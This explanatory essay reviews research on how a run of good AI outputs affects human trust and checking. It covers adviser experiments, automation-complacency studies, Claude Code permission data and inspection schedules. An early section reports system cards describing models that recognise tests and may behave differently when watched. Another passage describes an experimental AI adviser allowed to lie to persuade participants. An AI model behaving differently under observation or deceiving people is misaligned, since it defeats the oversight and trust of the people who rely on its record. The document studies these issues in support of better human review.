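The paper's abstract reports that trust rose after the larger drops, but its results section and conclusion report that trust fell. Either way, people classified images about as well after the bad period as before it, so they don't seem to have learned from it how to use the advice better.

### Records gathered under observation

An agent's working conditions can also change. Developers publish safety reports, called system cards, with new models, and some describe signs that a model recognised it was being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a run of correct test outputs puts an upper bound on its error rate only under testing. More test results of the same kind wouldn't show how often it makes errors outside testing.

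A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, and many ordinary errors come from a lack of skill, which being watched doesn't fix. Test recognition matters most for failures that depend on what the model is trying to do. For those failures, a record from supervised trials is weaker evidence about unsupervised work than its length suggests.

### How much should carry over

Some carry-over of trust between tasks is reasonable, as it was in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. An agent that fails at small bug fixes is probably a poor choice for migrations. How much carry-over is reasonable depends on the evidence.

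Suppose the reviewer thinks the agent's error rate is either 1% or 10% on easy changes, and either 10% or 50% on hard ones, with each equally likely. Before seeing any work, she expects it to get 30% of hard changes wrong. If she believes that an agent with the lower rate on easy changes always has the lower rate on hard ones too, the 48 easy successes alone lower her estimate to 10.4%, and adding the 2 hard ones lowers it to 10.1%. If she believes the two rates are unrelated, the easy successes don't affect her estimate for hard changes, and the whole record lowers it only to 19%.

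She can't tell from her 50 results which belief is right. She would need the error rates of many agents, or many versions of one agent, on both easy and hard changes. If those that did well on easy changes nearly always did well on hard ones, she could count most of the record as evidence about the hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux write that it is largely an open question whether AI systems keep the same ranking from one task to another.

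The same reasoning applies to updates. A common approach counts each old success as a fraction of a new one. If the reviewer counts each of her 50 old successes as a fifth of a new one, they equal 10 new successes, and her expected error rate from a uniform prior is 8.3% instead of 1.9%. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, develop a more cautious Bayesian method for using an old system's failure history to assess its replacement. Salako and Zhao explain that this work also covers an existing system that moves to a new environment.

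To choose the fraction, she could look at how earlier updates affected the error rate on her team's work. She could also run the new version on the 50 old tasks to see whether the update broke anything she had relied on, although this would again test mostly easy changes.

Checking a few hard changes directly can settle the question faster than arguing about correlation. In the example with two possible error rates, finding 8 more hard changes correct would bring the reviewer's estimate to about 10%, whether or not she believes the rates are related. These checks would take two hours at fifteen minutes each.

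## How a short track record affects acceptance of wrong answers

A good track record is harmful only if it leads someone to accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have rejected. Jones and colleagues looked for this effect in four experiments. In each experiment, an AI adviser built up a record over four conversations and then, in a fifth conversation, argued against whatever the participant believed.

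Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. The questions were hard, and people in the first experiment got 49% right. One was whether the water in a pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a canoe and puts it in the pool (it falls). Participants then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, usually for a minute or two each, and could change their answers afterwards.

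The adviser was a language model told to defend a particular answer and allowed to lie if that helped. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant in two of them and disagreed in the other two.

### Four conversations, then a fifth

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% of those for whom it had been right in two, and 61% of those for whom it had been wrong in all four. About half of the students received a false answer in the fifth conversation. Among these students, 96% of those for whom the adviser had always been right accepted the false answer, as did 71% of those for whom it had been right twice.

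Those two percentages represent 23 of 24 students and 15 of 21. If the record made no difference, a gap that large would arise about 4% of the time. If one more student in the mixed group had given in, the gap would not have been statistically significant. The researchers' planned comparison of the two records combined true and false answers. A perfect record moved students' confidence further than a mixed one, but the difference in how many students changed their answer could be due to chance.

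Students were also easy to persuade on the fifth question. For each student, the researchers chose a question the student had been least sure about, and average confidence was only 21%. They estimated that people that unsure would switch answers 40% of the time by chance alone. These students resemble a reviewer checking code in a language she barely knows, not one who knows the code well.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who got no feedback, and the effect of the track record disappeared. The table shows how often people ended up with the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

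| Experiment | Feedback | Fifth question | AI right 4 times | AI right twice | AI never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | One they had right and were sure about | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | One they had right and were sure about | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | One they were sure about, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | – |

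### Did the good record raise acceptance?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI tends to start high, and that people lose it rather than gain it. In the first experiment, students in the group whose adviser was always right accepted its answer in about 80% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any track record. By the fourth conversation, that rate had risen to 95%. In the mixed group, the rate fell from 77% to 54%.

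The rise from 80% to 95% is weak evidence that a good record builds trust. Only about 20 students in that group disagreed with the adviser in any one conversation, so the rise amounts to about three people. The second experiment suggests that a good record could raise acceptance only a little, because about 90% of students accepted the adviser's fifth answer without learning whether it had been right.

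The third experiment left more room for a rise because this time the fifth question was the one each of the 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly chose who got feedback. With feedback, the AI talked 67% of students out of their correct answer if it had been right four times, and 21% if it had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Chance could explain that last difference, so a bad record probably didn't make the AI more persuasive, but there is no sign that it made the AI less persuasive.

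Without feedback, about 44% of students gave up a correct answer. Four confirmed successes raised that to 67%, and four confirmed failures lowered it to 21%. The two effects were about the same size, which fits poorly with the idea that people only lose trust. However, students also learned from the feedback that two of their own confident answers were wrong, so some of the rise to 67% may come from students trusting themselves less.

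The fourth experiment used adults recruited online and gave everyone feedback. Among people who disagreed with the AI, 83% accepted its answer in the first conversation and 90% did after four correct answers, a difference that chance could explain. But this comparison understates the effect of the record, because the AI was usually right in those first disagreements and right only half the time in the last ones. In the mixed-record group, where the AI's first answer was right about as often as its last, people accepted its answer in 74% of first disagreements. Acceptance rose from this baseline to 90% after a perfect record and fell to 55% after a mixed one. The researchers hadn't planned to use this baseline, though, and the rise just misses statistical significance if the analysis uses first conversations from both groups and adjusts for whether the AI was right.

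From the start, people seem to accept most of what an AI tells them. Seeing a few of its answers confirmed as correct probably makes them accept even more when they have a reason to resist, such as already knowing the right answer.

The AI's arguments also had a large effect. Half of the students in the third experiment had no conversation and only saw a message that labelled one answer correct. After four correct messages, 25% of them accepted a false fifth one, compared with 67% of the students who had talked to the AI. A coding agent that explains its changes is more like the conversation than the message, although it isn't normally told to lie. The researchers also didn't pay the students for being right, so the students lost no money by accepting a wrong answer.

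Across the experiments, people who rated themselves as experts in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others, but those who enjoy thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to persuade.

### The same record from a human adviser

In the fourth experiment, some of the advisers were other participants, who got the same instructions to defend an assigned answer. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's answer 65% of the time. The gap was already there in first conversations, before either kind of adviser had a track record. When the adviser disagreed with them in those conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and a human's answer 50% of the time.

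A perfect record also helped humans much less. They won 51% of the final conversations after being right four times and 45% after being right twice, a difference that could be due to chance.

The human advisers were strangers, though, and they often didn't understand the answers they were defending. Even when they had the right answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One explained that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". Participants thought human and AI advisers with perfect records had made false statements about equally often, but they rated the AI as more reliable (5.4 against 4.3 out of 7). Participants may reasonably have decided that a person who reached the right answer with a bad argument was lucky. This experiment can't show whether a reviewer would give an AI more credit than a competent colleague with the same record.

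### An error that nobody catches counts as a success

In everyday use, people seldom get feedback as quick and clear as in the first experiment. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask an AI about things they don't already know, so they have trouble noticing its mistakes. Some questions never get a definite answer, and the results of following financial or career advice may take years to appear, by which time many other things have affected them.

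A code reviewer gets some feedback from automated tests and from users who report bugs. But a bug may surface months later, or another team may fix it without telling her. Until then, the faulty change looks like one more success. The error rate she observes is therefore

observed error rate = error rate × checking rate × detection rate.

Suppose the coding agent gets 10% of its changes wrong, the reviewer checks 30% of them at random, and she catches 60% of the wrong ones she checks. Out of 1,000 changes, 100 are wrong. She checks 30 of those and catches 18, so 82 get through. If she assumes the other 982 changes are correct, she will estimate the agent's error rate at 1.8% instead of 10%.

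She can easily fix part of this mistake by counting only the 300 changes she examined, which gives an error rate of 6% (18 out of 300). As long as she picks those changes at random, the share of changes she checks no longer affects the estimate. The remaining gap, between 6% and 10%, comes from errors she missed in the changes she examined.

The mistake gets worse if she uses the observed error rate to decide how much to check. Suppose she would check everything at an error rate of 10%, half at 5%, and so on in proportion. The agent makes 1,000 changes a month, and she starts by checking them all. The agent still gets 10% wrong, and she still catches 60% of the wrong changes she checks.

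| Month | Checking rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Observed error rate | Apparent reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60 | 40 | 6.0% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 60% | 36 | 64 | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 36% | 22 | 78 | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 22% | 13 | 87 | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| 5 | 13% | 8 | 92 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| 6 | 8% | 5 | 95 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The agent hasn't improved. She finds fewer errors because she checks less, which leads her to check even less the next month. Under her rule, each month's checking rate is 0.6 times the previous month's (10 × 0.1 × 0.6). If she had counted only the changes she examined, she would have found errors in 6% of them every month, and her checking rate would have stayed at 60% from the second month on.

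Bug reports can also stop her checking rate from continuing to fall. If one in five of the errors she misses is reported to her within the month, her checking rate under the same rule settles at about 38%.

The loop follows from the arithmetic only if people treat unconfirmed outputs as successes. The second experiment by Jones and colleagues gives no sign that they do, since people who got no feedback didn't become easier to persuade from one conversation to the next. But four conversations are few, and acceptance was high to begin with.

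*The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) provides better evidence. The researchers asked people to review an AI's labels for 40 photographs of insects and spiders. Only 19 of the labels were right, and the reviewers got no feedback, so they had to spot the errors themselves. Those with little or no knowledge of insects considerably overestimated the system's accuracy and trusted it much more than people who had studied entomology. The researchers suggest that the novices couldn't tell when a label was wrong. Each label came with an expert-drawn highlight of the features that identify the animal, which may have made wrong labels more convincing.

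Noticing an AI's errors may not be enough to lower a reviewer's trust in it. In the no-feedback conversations of the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, when the AI disagreed with students during the first four rounds, they accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. They evidently found many of the false answers suspicious. But in the fifth round, an AI that had defended four false answers was at least as persuasive as one that had defended four true ones. The researchers suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. A reviewer who rewrites a suspicious change without finding out whether it was wrong may likewise never count it against the agent.

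### What people can learn from feedback

People can learn to correct for a consistently misleading AI if they get prompt feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people one-second animations of coloured dots, each followed by an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that judgment. Participants had to say whether the AI was right. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so participants could rely only on the confidence score and the feedback after each of the 50 trials.

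For one group, the AI was overconfident. Its confidence was typically about 88% when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, so the best policy was to reject any answer with less than 75% confidence. Participants judged 62% of the wrong answers to be correct in the first ten trials, but only 19% in the last ten, when they also recognised 92% of the right answers. People adapted about as well to an underconfident AI.

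People found the task much harder when the confidence score was backwards, so that the AI was more likely to be right when it reported *low* confidence. In that group, 44% of people still got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. People reasonably assumed at first that higher confidence meant higher accuracy, and many never dropped that assumption.

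This setting is unusually good for learning. The AI was wrong half the time, so people saw roughly 25 errors in a session of about nine minutes, each with immediate feedback. A reviewer whose agent gets 5% of its changes wrong would need confirmed results for about 500 changes to see 25 errors. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when people find out the correct answer late or never.

### Good and bad first impressions

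A streak might matter more at the start of a record, when people are forming an impression of the system. To test this, Nourani and colleagues showed all participants the same 40 photographs, but half saw all the correct labels first and half saw all the wrong labels first. The order made no detectable difference to the novices. Among the 55 people with at least a year of university courses in entomology, those who saw the correct labels first trusted the system more on average, and most of them later said their trust had fallen as errors appeared. Of the 27 who saw the wrong labels first, only 8 said their trust had risen as the system improved, and 11 said they had never trusted it. One noticed that its accuracy "got much better towards the end", but had given up on it by then.

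The difference in average trust could have arisen without bias. Participants rated their trust after every five photographs, so someone who simply reported the share of correct labels so far would average 80% if the correct ones came first and 17% if they came last. The final estimates of accuracy are a better test for bias, because by then everyone had seen the same 19 correct and 21 wrong labels. Among participants who knew about insects, those estimates still depended on the order. On a trust questionnaire given at the end, the effect of order just missed statistical significance.

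First impressions of a system may also affect how many errors people make. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes an experiment in which people who saw a system's strengths early made significantly more errors, because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses early made fewer errors but underestimated the system.

*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people over three sessions held two days apart. In each session, participants searched a website twice for the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements, and could ask an AI for a suggestion. The AI's suggestions were either all correct or all wrong within a session, and the researchers tested all eight possible orders of correct and wrong sessions.

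People who got good advice only in the first of three sessions trusted the AI more, on average over the three, than people who got it only in the last. The researchers take this as evidence that first impressions matter, but the same result can appear even if people always give the most weight to the latest session. Suppose trust starts at 50%, moves halfway to 100% after a good session and halfway to zero after a bad one. If the good session comes first, trust goes to 75%, 38% and 19%, an average of 44%. If it comes last, trust goes to 25%, 13% and 56%, an average of 31%.

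When two of the three sessions were good, the order made no detectable difference to average trust. People who had a bad first session and then two good ones trusted the AI more after each good session, so the damage from a bad start wasn't permanent. The effect of an early mistake also faded in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, where 68 people saw a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions and the third answer was wrong. Their trust fell immediately, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later. Freel and colleagues found slightly lower trust when an AI's only mistake came last than when it came first.

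Besides trust, Tolmeijer and colleagues recorded how often people submitted a wrong house after looking at the AI's suggestion. When the AI gave good advice in the first session and bad advice in the second, people submitted its wrong suggestions 30% to 44% of the time in the second session, depending on the group and the search. When its advice was bad in both sessions, they did so 0% to 20% of the time. People could click on the suggested house to check it against the list, and they lost a bonus if they submitted a wrong one.

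The pattern didn't last into the third session. People who had had two good sessions submitted only 11% of the wrong suggestions, about the same share as people who had never had good advice. Each group had only about 25 people, and not all of them asked for suggestions, so the percentages are rough. Participants had also become better at the task, finding the right house in 92% of searches in the third session, compared with 66% in the second. People who can easily find the right house themselves have less reason to rely on the AI's record.

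## How checking declines after a run of good outputs

Someone who accepts an AI's wrong answer may have examined it and found it convincing, or may not have examined it at all. Experiments with AI advisers mostly record only what people accept. Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators have measured the checking itself, in work going back more than thirty years.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a computer flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten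 minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation stayed equally reliable were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, people did it very well, whether or not the reliability varied.

Detection in such tasks can fall below one failure in five, as it did for one group in the experiment by Singh and colleagues.

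A good AI system may make only one serious mistake in a long stretch of work. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people would catch a single failure in a half-hour session. People missed it more often when they had other tasks to do, and when it came near the end of the session rather than near the start.

The 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't overcome it. A code reviewer who also has her own code to write faces similar competition for her attention.

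### Five correct diagnoses or twenty

The automation in the 1993 experiment kept failing, so the experiment can't show what happens as a run without failures gets longer. Researchers in Berlin, who found a way to record what people check, ran the closest test of this.

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants could look up the readings behind a diagnosis before accepting it, and the researchers recorded which readings were opened. Participants opened too few to verify the diagnoses fully, and those who checked least were more likely to accept a wrong one. In this and two similar experiments, 20% to 75% of people accepted a wrong diagnosis after the aid had worked properly for a while.

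Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, varied the length of that period. Their 88 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, the aid named the cause, and the student confirmed or rejected its diagnosis. To check it, the student had to click on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which then stayed visible for ten seconds. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a signal that appeared at random. All the students had learned to find the faults by hand and passed a test. The researchers had told them that the aid was not perfect and to check every diagnosis.

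Half of the students saw five correct diagnoses before a wrong one, and half saw 20. Some in each half had also seen the aid fail at the start. The table shows how many accepted the final, wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| A failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Students accepted the wrong diagnosis about as often after 20 correct diagnoses (5 of 44) as after five (6 of 44). The groups were small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the longer run goes from about 16 percentage points fewer acceptances to about 12 more, so a moderate harmful effect is still possible.

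One early failure made a clearer difference than 15 extra successes, cutting acceptance from 9 of 44 students to 2 of 44.

Reichenbach and colleagues also tracked trust and checking in the two groups with the longer run. Among students who hadn't seen the aid fail early, trust started high and rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but checking did not fall significantly. On average, these students opened 92.0% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 97.4% for those who had seen an early failure.

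This is some evidence against the idea that a longer clean record makes people check less. But the experiment compared 20 successes with five, not with none, and the aid had also been right throughout a practice trial. All the students had therefore seen several correct outputs, which may have been enough to have the full effect on checking.

The records of what students opened also show the limits of counting checks. Of the 11 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped a reading they needed. The other five had opened everything, a checking rate of 100%, but four of them seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in.

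### When checking less is the right choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised an objection in 2000 that applies to all these experiments. An operator with several things to watch can't watch all of them all the time, and should check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one. Even an operator who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator".

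Suppose a failure shows on a gauge for 10 seconds, and an operator with other work to do should ideally check that gauge every 30 seconds. She will miss two out of three failures even if she checks exactly that often. A researcher who recorded only her detection rate would call her complacent. To find out whether she is, the researcher has to record how often she checks and compare that with how often she should.

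The 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues doesn't meet this standard, because it measured the share of failures people caught. The Berlin experiments come closer, because they recorded what people looked at and compared it with everything they needed to look at for a full check. But a full check isn't necessarily the best one. A student who opens 92% of the readings and has more time for the other tasks may be making a sensible trade, although here the student would also be ignoring an instruction.

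*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, then looks for the strategy with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Weighing the effort of a check against the harm of an error can also lead to the same strategy at different levels of reliability. If checking is worthwhile at any error rate above 1%, every output is worth checking whether the system errs 10% or 40% of the time.

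Comparing the model with data from earlier experiments gave mixed results. People with steady, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the others did. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would have made them less efficient. Their poor detection may have had some other cause, such as not yet knowing how best to divide their attention.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

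The most direct evidence about AI agents comes from a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user's permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The test examined how well people handle these requests.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

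Those figures may not show a decline in checking, though they look like one. The testers worked in an environment that the researchers had set up for the study, not on their own code, so they had little to lose. Some may have read the command and decided that it couldn't matter there, and the study's data don't distinguish them from the testers who didn't read it.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study to announce that an automated check would replace most permission requests for many customers, and it reports that this check blocked 89% of the same commands. The human figures may still be right, but an independent team might have chosen other commands or testers with more at stake.

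The main problem with the evidence for the decline is that Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous command would appear in a session. If it didn't, testers who met the command after 50 requests may have differed from those who met it earlier, perhaps because they clicked through requests quickly and so saw more of them.

Suppose careful testers catch 20% of dangerous commands and hurried ones catch 4%, no matter when the command appears. If four in five of the early commands went to careful testers, but only one in 20 of the late ones did, the catch rate would fall from 17% to 5% even if nobody became less attentive. Such an extreme difference in who saw which commands seems unlikely, so some of the decline probably does come from falling attention, but how much is unknown.

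The low early catch rate may matter more than the decline. If testers had kept catching 17% of dangerous commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, and would still have approved about 874 instead of 910. So roughly 96% of the misses would have happened without any decline. Most testers were approving dangerous commands before they had seen a long run of harmless ones.

Whether the testers were complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard depends on whether reading every request was worth the time. Suppose reading a request takes five seconds and repairing the damage from a dangerous command takes 40 hours. If reading always caught the danger, it would save time overall whenever more than one request in 28,800 was dangerous. For someone who catches only 17% of dangerous requests, the threshold is about one in 4,900. In the study, one request per session was dangerous,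 which is far above either threshold, but the testers didn't know that. Whether it makes sense to read every request in ordinary work depends on how often agents propose something dangerous, which the study didn't measure.

### What users do over months

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed it to "approval fatigue". But if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The rise from 93% doesn't show that people have become less careful either, since both the agent and its users may have changed in between.

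The same people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code asks them to approve, compared with 3% of single requests, so they are still paying some attention to the agent. A plan also gives them more to disagree with, since they may reject one without finding a mistake if they prefer another approach. Concentrating on plans could be a good use of limited time because one decision covers many later actions, but it won't catch a dangerous command that the plan never mentioned.

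According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands or used the mode that skips permissions, and 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. The 97% therefore applies only to the permission requests that remain.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40%. Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign of "a steady accumulation of trust", but notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may only have been slow to change a setting they disliked.

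Users who reach 750 sessions also aren't typical. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. If heavy users approved automatically more often from the start, the curve would rise even if no one's behavior changed.

Interruptions, however, rose over the same range of experience. Users with about ten sessions stopped Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

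If so, they have changed how they check more than how much they check. But interruptions are a poor measure of checking. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Interrupting is also the only way for someone who approves everything automatically to object in the middle of a turn. The rise from 5% to 9% shows that many experienced users are still watching, but not whether they catch as many errors as they would by approving each step.

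The agents' error rate may also have changed. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Intervening less could be a reasonable response to a better agent. But among customers who build on Anthropic's models directly, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Approving every step gets less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may check complex tasks least, even though more can go wrong in them.

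### Four causes of the same decline

At least four things could make a reviewer catch fewer errors as a good run gets longer. One is *higher trust*, where she concludes from the record that she can safely check less. Another is *habituation*, where people respond less to something that keeps recurring, such as a ticking clock or an identical permission box. The third is *fatigue*, where attention declines with time on the job. The fourth is the *rare-target effect*, where people tend to miss things they seldom encounter, even when looking for them.

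The causes can operate together, but each predicts something different.

| Cause | Detection falls with | After a rest | After the reviewer notices an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher trust | The number of apparent successes | Stays low | Recovers, for that kind of output |
| Habituation | The number of similar-looking requests | Partly recovers | Recovers briefly |
| Fatigue | Time spent working | Recovers | Changes little |
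| Rare targets | The rarity of errors | Stays low | Changes little unless errors become common |

In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who saw the aid fail early trusted it less and opened more of the readings for the rest of the session, which lasted about two hours. Their lower trust is the best explanation for the extra checking.

A failure also seems to make people more careful only with the function that failed. In another Berlin experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms during training and told the others only that failures might happen. Those who had experienced missed alarms relied less on the alarms afterwards, but they didn't check the aid's diagnoses any better or accept fewer wrong ones. If the missed alarms had made people more alert in general,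 they should have checked the diagnoses better too.

Rising trust doesn't always reduce checking. The students who saw 20 correct diagnoses in a row grew more trusting but kept checking. They had been told to check everything, and each check took only a few clicks. A reviewer with a queue of fifteen-minute reviews has much more reason to check less as her trust grows, especially if she counts unexamined outputs as successes.

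Fatigue makes people worse at monitoring, but it doesn't explain every decline in checking. In experiments for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, people who watched a simulated radar display became about 10% less accurate within half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. But fatigue can't explain why steady automation led to worse detection than changeable automation in the 1993 study, because both groups worked for equally long. It also can't easily explain why a user would start a session with permission requests turned off, since that user hasn't yet seen any requests in that session.

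Habituation would explain why people approve single commands with little scrutiny but challenge plans. Their overall trust in the agent can't explain the difference, because the agent is the same in both cases. Habituation may also explain why the students who opened every reading didn't notice what the readings showed, since they had repeated the same routine many times.

People may start monitoring a system less without forming any opinion of its reliability. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) simulates an operator using connectionist principles, the approach behind neural networks. The model reproduces the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability, the effect of task complexity and the benefit of occasionally returning control to the operator. This fit doesn't prove that people work the same way, but it makes learned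 inattention a serious alternative to a deliberate decision to trust as an explanation for reduced monitoring.

### Errors too rare to notice

Unlike the other three, the rare-target effect can make reviewers miss more even when they are rested, suspicious and looking at everything. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated the effect in a task that resembles baggage screening, in which people looked for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

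People miss rare targets partly because they give up each search sooner when they rarely find anything. They may also get into the habit of pressing the "nothing there" key. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff found that people rarely missed rare targets if they could correct their last response, which suggests that they had often seen the target just too late to stop themselves pressing the key. Wolfe's group later found that letting people correct a response doesn't help with every kind of target. A reviewer can likewise approve a command and notice the problem a moment later, when it may be impossible to undo.

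If code review works the same way, a reviewer will catch a smaller share of errors as the agent gets better. She'll probably overestimate what a clean run proves, because she remembers how many errors she caught when they were common.

A better agent still leaves fewer errors behind. With the figures from the baggage task, 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 50% contain 500 errors, of which she misses 35. At an error rate of 1%, there are ten errors and she misses three. The number of missed errors falls to about a twelfth, while the number of errors falls to a fiftieth. (Finding a tool in a picture is a quick visual task, and the effect may be larger or smaller when the reviewer has to work out what a program does.)

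All four causes could explain the decline in Anthropic's study. After 50 uneventful requests, a tester had more reason to trust the agent, had seen more identical boxes, had been working for longer and had not yet seen anything dangerous. To separate the causes, a new version of the study would need to vary one factor at a time and assign testers at random.

A ten-minute break after the fiftieth request should bring the catch rate back towards 17% if fatigue caused the decline, but not if testers had decided to trust the agent. A permission box with an unfamiliar layout should help testers who had become habituated, but not those who were tired. An obvious but harmless mistake by the agent shortly before the dangerous command would give testers who had been relying on its record a reason to start reading again. Making one request in ten dangerous would test for the rare-target effect, but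 testers who caught several dangerous commands would also trust the agent less, so the researchers would need to ask them about their trust too.

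## Inspection schedules that a lucky run cannot relax too early

A reviewer may check less after a run of good outputs. Whatever the reason, she can limit this effect by deciding beforehand how much to check and which results will change that amount. Such a rule is called an *inspection schedule*. Factories have used them since the 1940s because their inspectors also get mostly good items and can't examine them all.

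### Dodge's streak rule

Harold Dodge, who worked on quality control for the Bell Telephone system, published the first schedule for a continuous stream of items in 1943. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, reviews it and several dozen descendants. It has three steps:

1. Check every item until i in a row are good.
2. Then check only a fraction f of the items, picked at random.
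3. On finding a bad item, go back to step 1.

The inspector also repairs or replaces every bad item she finds.

Suppose the coding agent gets 10% of its changes wrong, and the reviewer uses i = 20 and f = one in ten. Suppose also, for now, that she catches every error she reads. On average, she reads about 72 changes before she sees 20 good ones in a row. She then reads one change in ten, and one in ten of those is wrong, so it takes another 100 changes on average before she finds an error and returns to reading everything. In a cycle of 172 changes, she reads 82, or 48%. The 100 changes in the second step contain ten errors, and she finds one of them. The other nine get through, which is 5.2% of the 172 changes.

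The general formulas, for an error rate p, are

share of outputs checked: F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

errors that get through, as a share of all outputs: p × (1 − F).

If she requires 60 good changes in a row instead of 20, the same agent needs about 5,555 changes to produce the streak. She reads 98% of its work, and only 0.16% of all changes are errors that get through.

| Agent's error rate | i = 20: checked | i = 20: errors that get through | i = 60: checked | i = 60: errors that get through |
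|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 0.9% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 3% | 17% | 2.5% | 41% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 24% | 3.8% | 71% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 48% | 5.2% | 98% | 0.16% |
| 20% | 91% | 1.9% | 100% | almost none |

Under either rule, a mediocre agent gets the most errors past the reviewer. A very bad agent almost never produces the required streak, so the reviewer keeps reading everything, and a very good one makes few errors to miss. With i = 20, missed errors peak at about 5.2% of all outputs, when the agent is wrong about 10% of the time. With i = 60, they peak at 1.8%, when the agent is wrong 3.4% of the time.

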